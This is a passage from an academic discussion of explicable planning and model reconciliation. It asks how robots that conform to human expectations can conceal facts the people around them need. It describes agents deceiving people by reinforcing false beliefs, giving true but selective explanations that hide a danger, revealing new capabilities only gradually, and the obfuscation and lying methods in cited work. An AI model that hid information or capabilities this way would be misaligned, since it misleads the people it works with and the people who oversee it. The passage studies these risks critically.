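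The schedule with the highest explicability score left people falsely believing that the roads were clear, even though the score allows for learning. The schedule never gave them a reason to doubt that belief. Only the taxi's payoff counted against this schedule.

### When expected behaviour hides something

The taxi example illustrates a general objection to explicable behaviour, that an agent can look normal by concealing a difference the human ought to know about. Kulkarni and colleagues mention that in the extreme case, an agent could deceive people by conforming to their wrong expectations or reinforcing them.

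The concealment may matter after the task is over. If the robot drives round the cup and puts the box beside the person, she still thinks the cup is empty and may knock it over when she reaches for the box. Neither value in the handover includes that risk, because both models end with the delivery. A bound on the agent's value can therefore keep the robot from spilling the water, but it doesn't prevent her from spilling it afterwards.

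The usual reply is that the agent can both conform and explain. Sreedharan and colleagues treat messages as actions within the plan, each with its own cost, so the planner can choose when to send one. Some ordinary actions also inform the human. A robot that opens a door the human thought was locked doesn't need to tell her it was unlocked. In the map study, a few of the people who explained routes also left out facts that a teammate could work out by watching.

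Full disclosure isn't always best, since a commander in an emergency may have no attention to spare and the radio link may be poor. Chakraborti and colleagues also describe a robot whose software update has just given it new abilities. It could keep to its old manoeuvres for most tasks and reveal the new ones gradually, to avoid alarming the people around it. This seems reasonable as long as nobody's safety depends on knowing what the robot can do.

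MEGA's explanations can be true and still leave out what matters. It makes only corrections that bring the human's model closer to the agent's, but it chooses them to make a plan look optimal in as few words as possible. That is why the robot in the handover mentions its reward and not the water. Replacing the weight with a floor of 85 on the agent's value would help. The floor excludes near placement and leaves two options that need only one correction each: tell the human about the water and take the detour, or tell her about the reward and use far placement. A designer could require the first, or have the robot mention the water whatever it does. The planner would then need some measure of which false beliefs are dangerous to her, which explanation length doesn't provide.

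Sreedharan and colleagues warn that an agent able to model people's beliefs can also manipulate them, and their book includes methods for obfuscation and lying. A planner allowed to make false statements would often find a shorter way to make its plan look good. The restriction to true corrections therefore has to be a firm rule, because other considerations could outweigh a penalty for lying.

Whether model reconciliation is appropriate also depends on what $r_H$ stands for. If the person only believes that the robot's job is to bring things within reach, the robot can correct her, and she is no longer surprised when it puts the box far away. If she wants the box within reach, learning that the robot earns the same reward at either spot gives her no reason to change her mind, so the robot's reward is what needs correcting.

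The agent can be wrong about facts too. If someone has emptied the cup since the robot last looked, the robot's explanation would replace the human's true belief with a false one. A proposal in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) lets reconciliation change either side's model. The exchange begins when the human interrupts or when the robot notices her doing something it didn't expect. The researchers plan to test with people whether repeated exchanges bring both models closer to the truth, as well as to each other. Measuring agreement alone wouldn't show this, because two models can agree and both be wrong.
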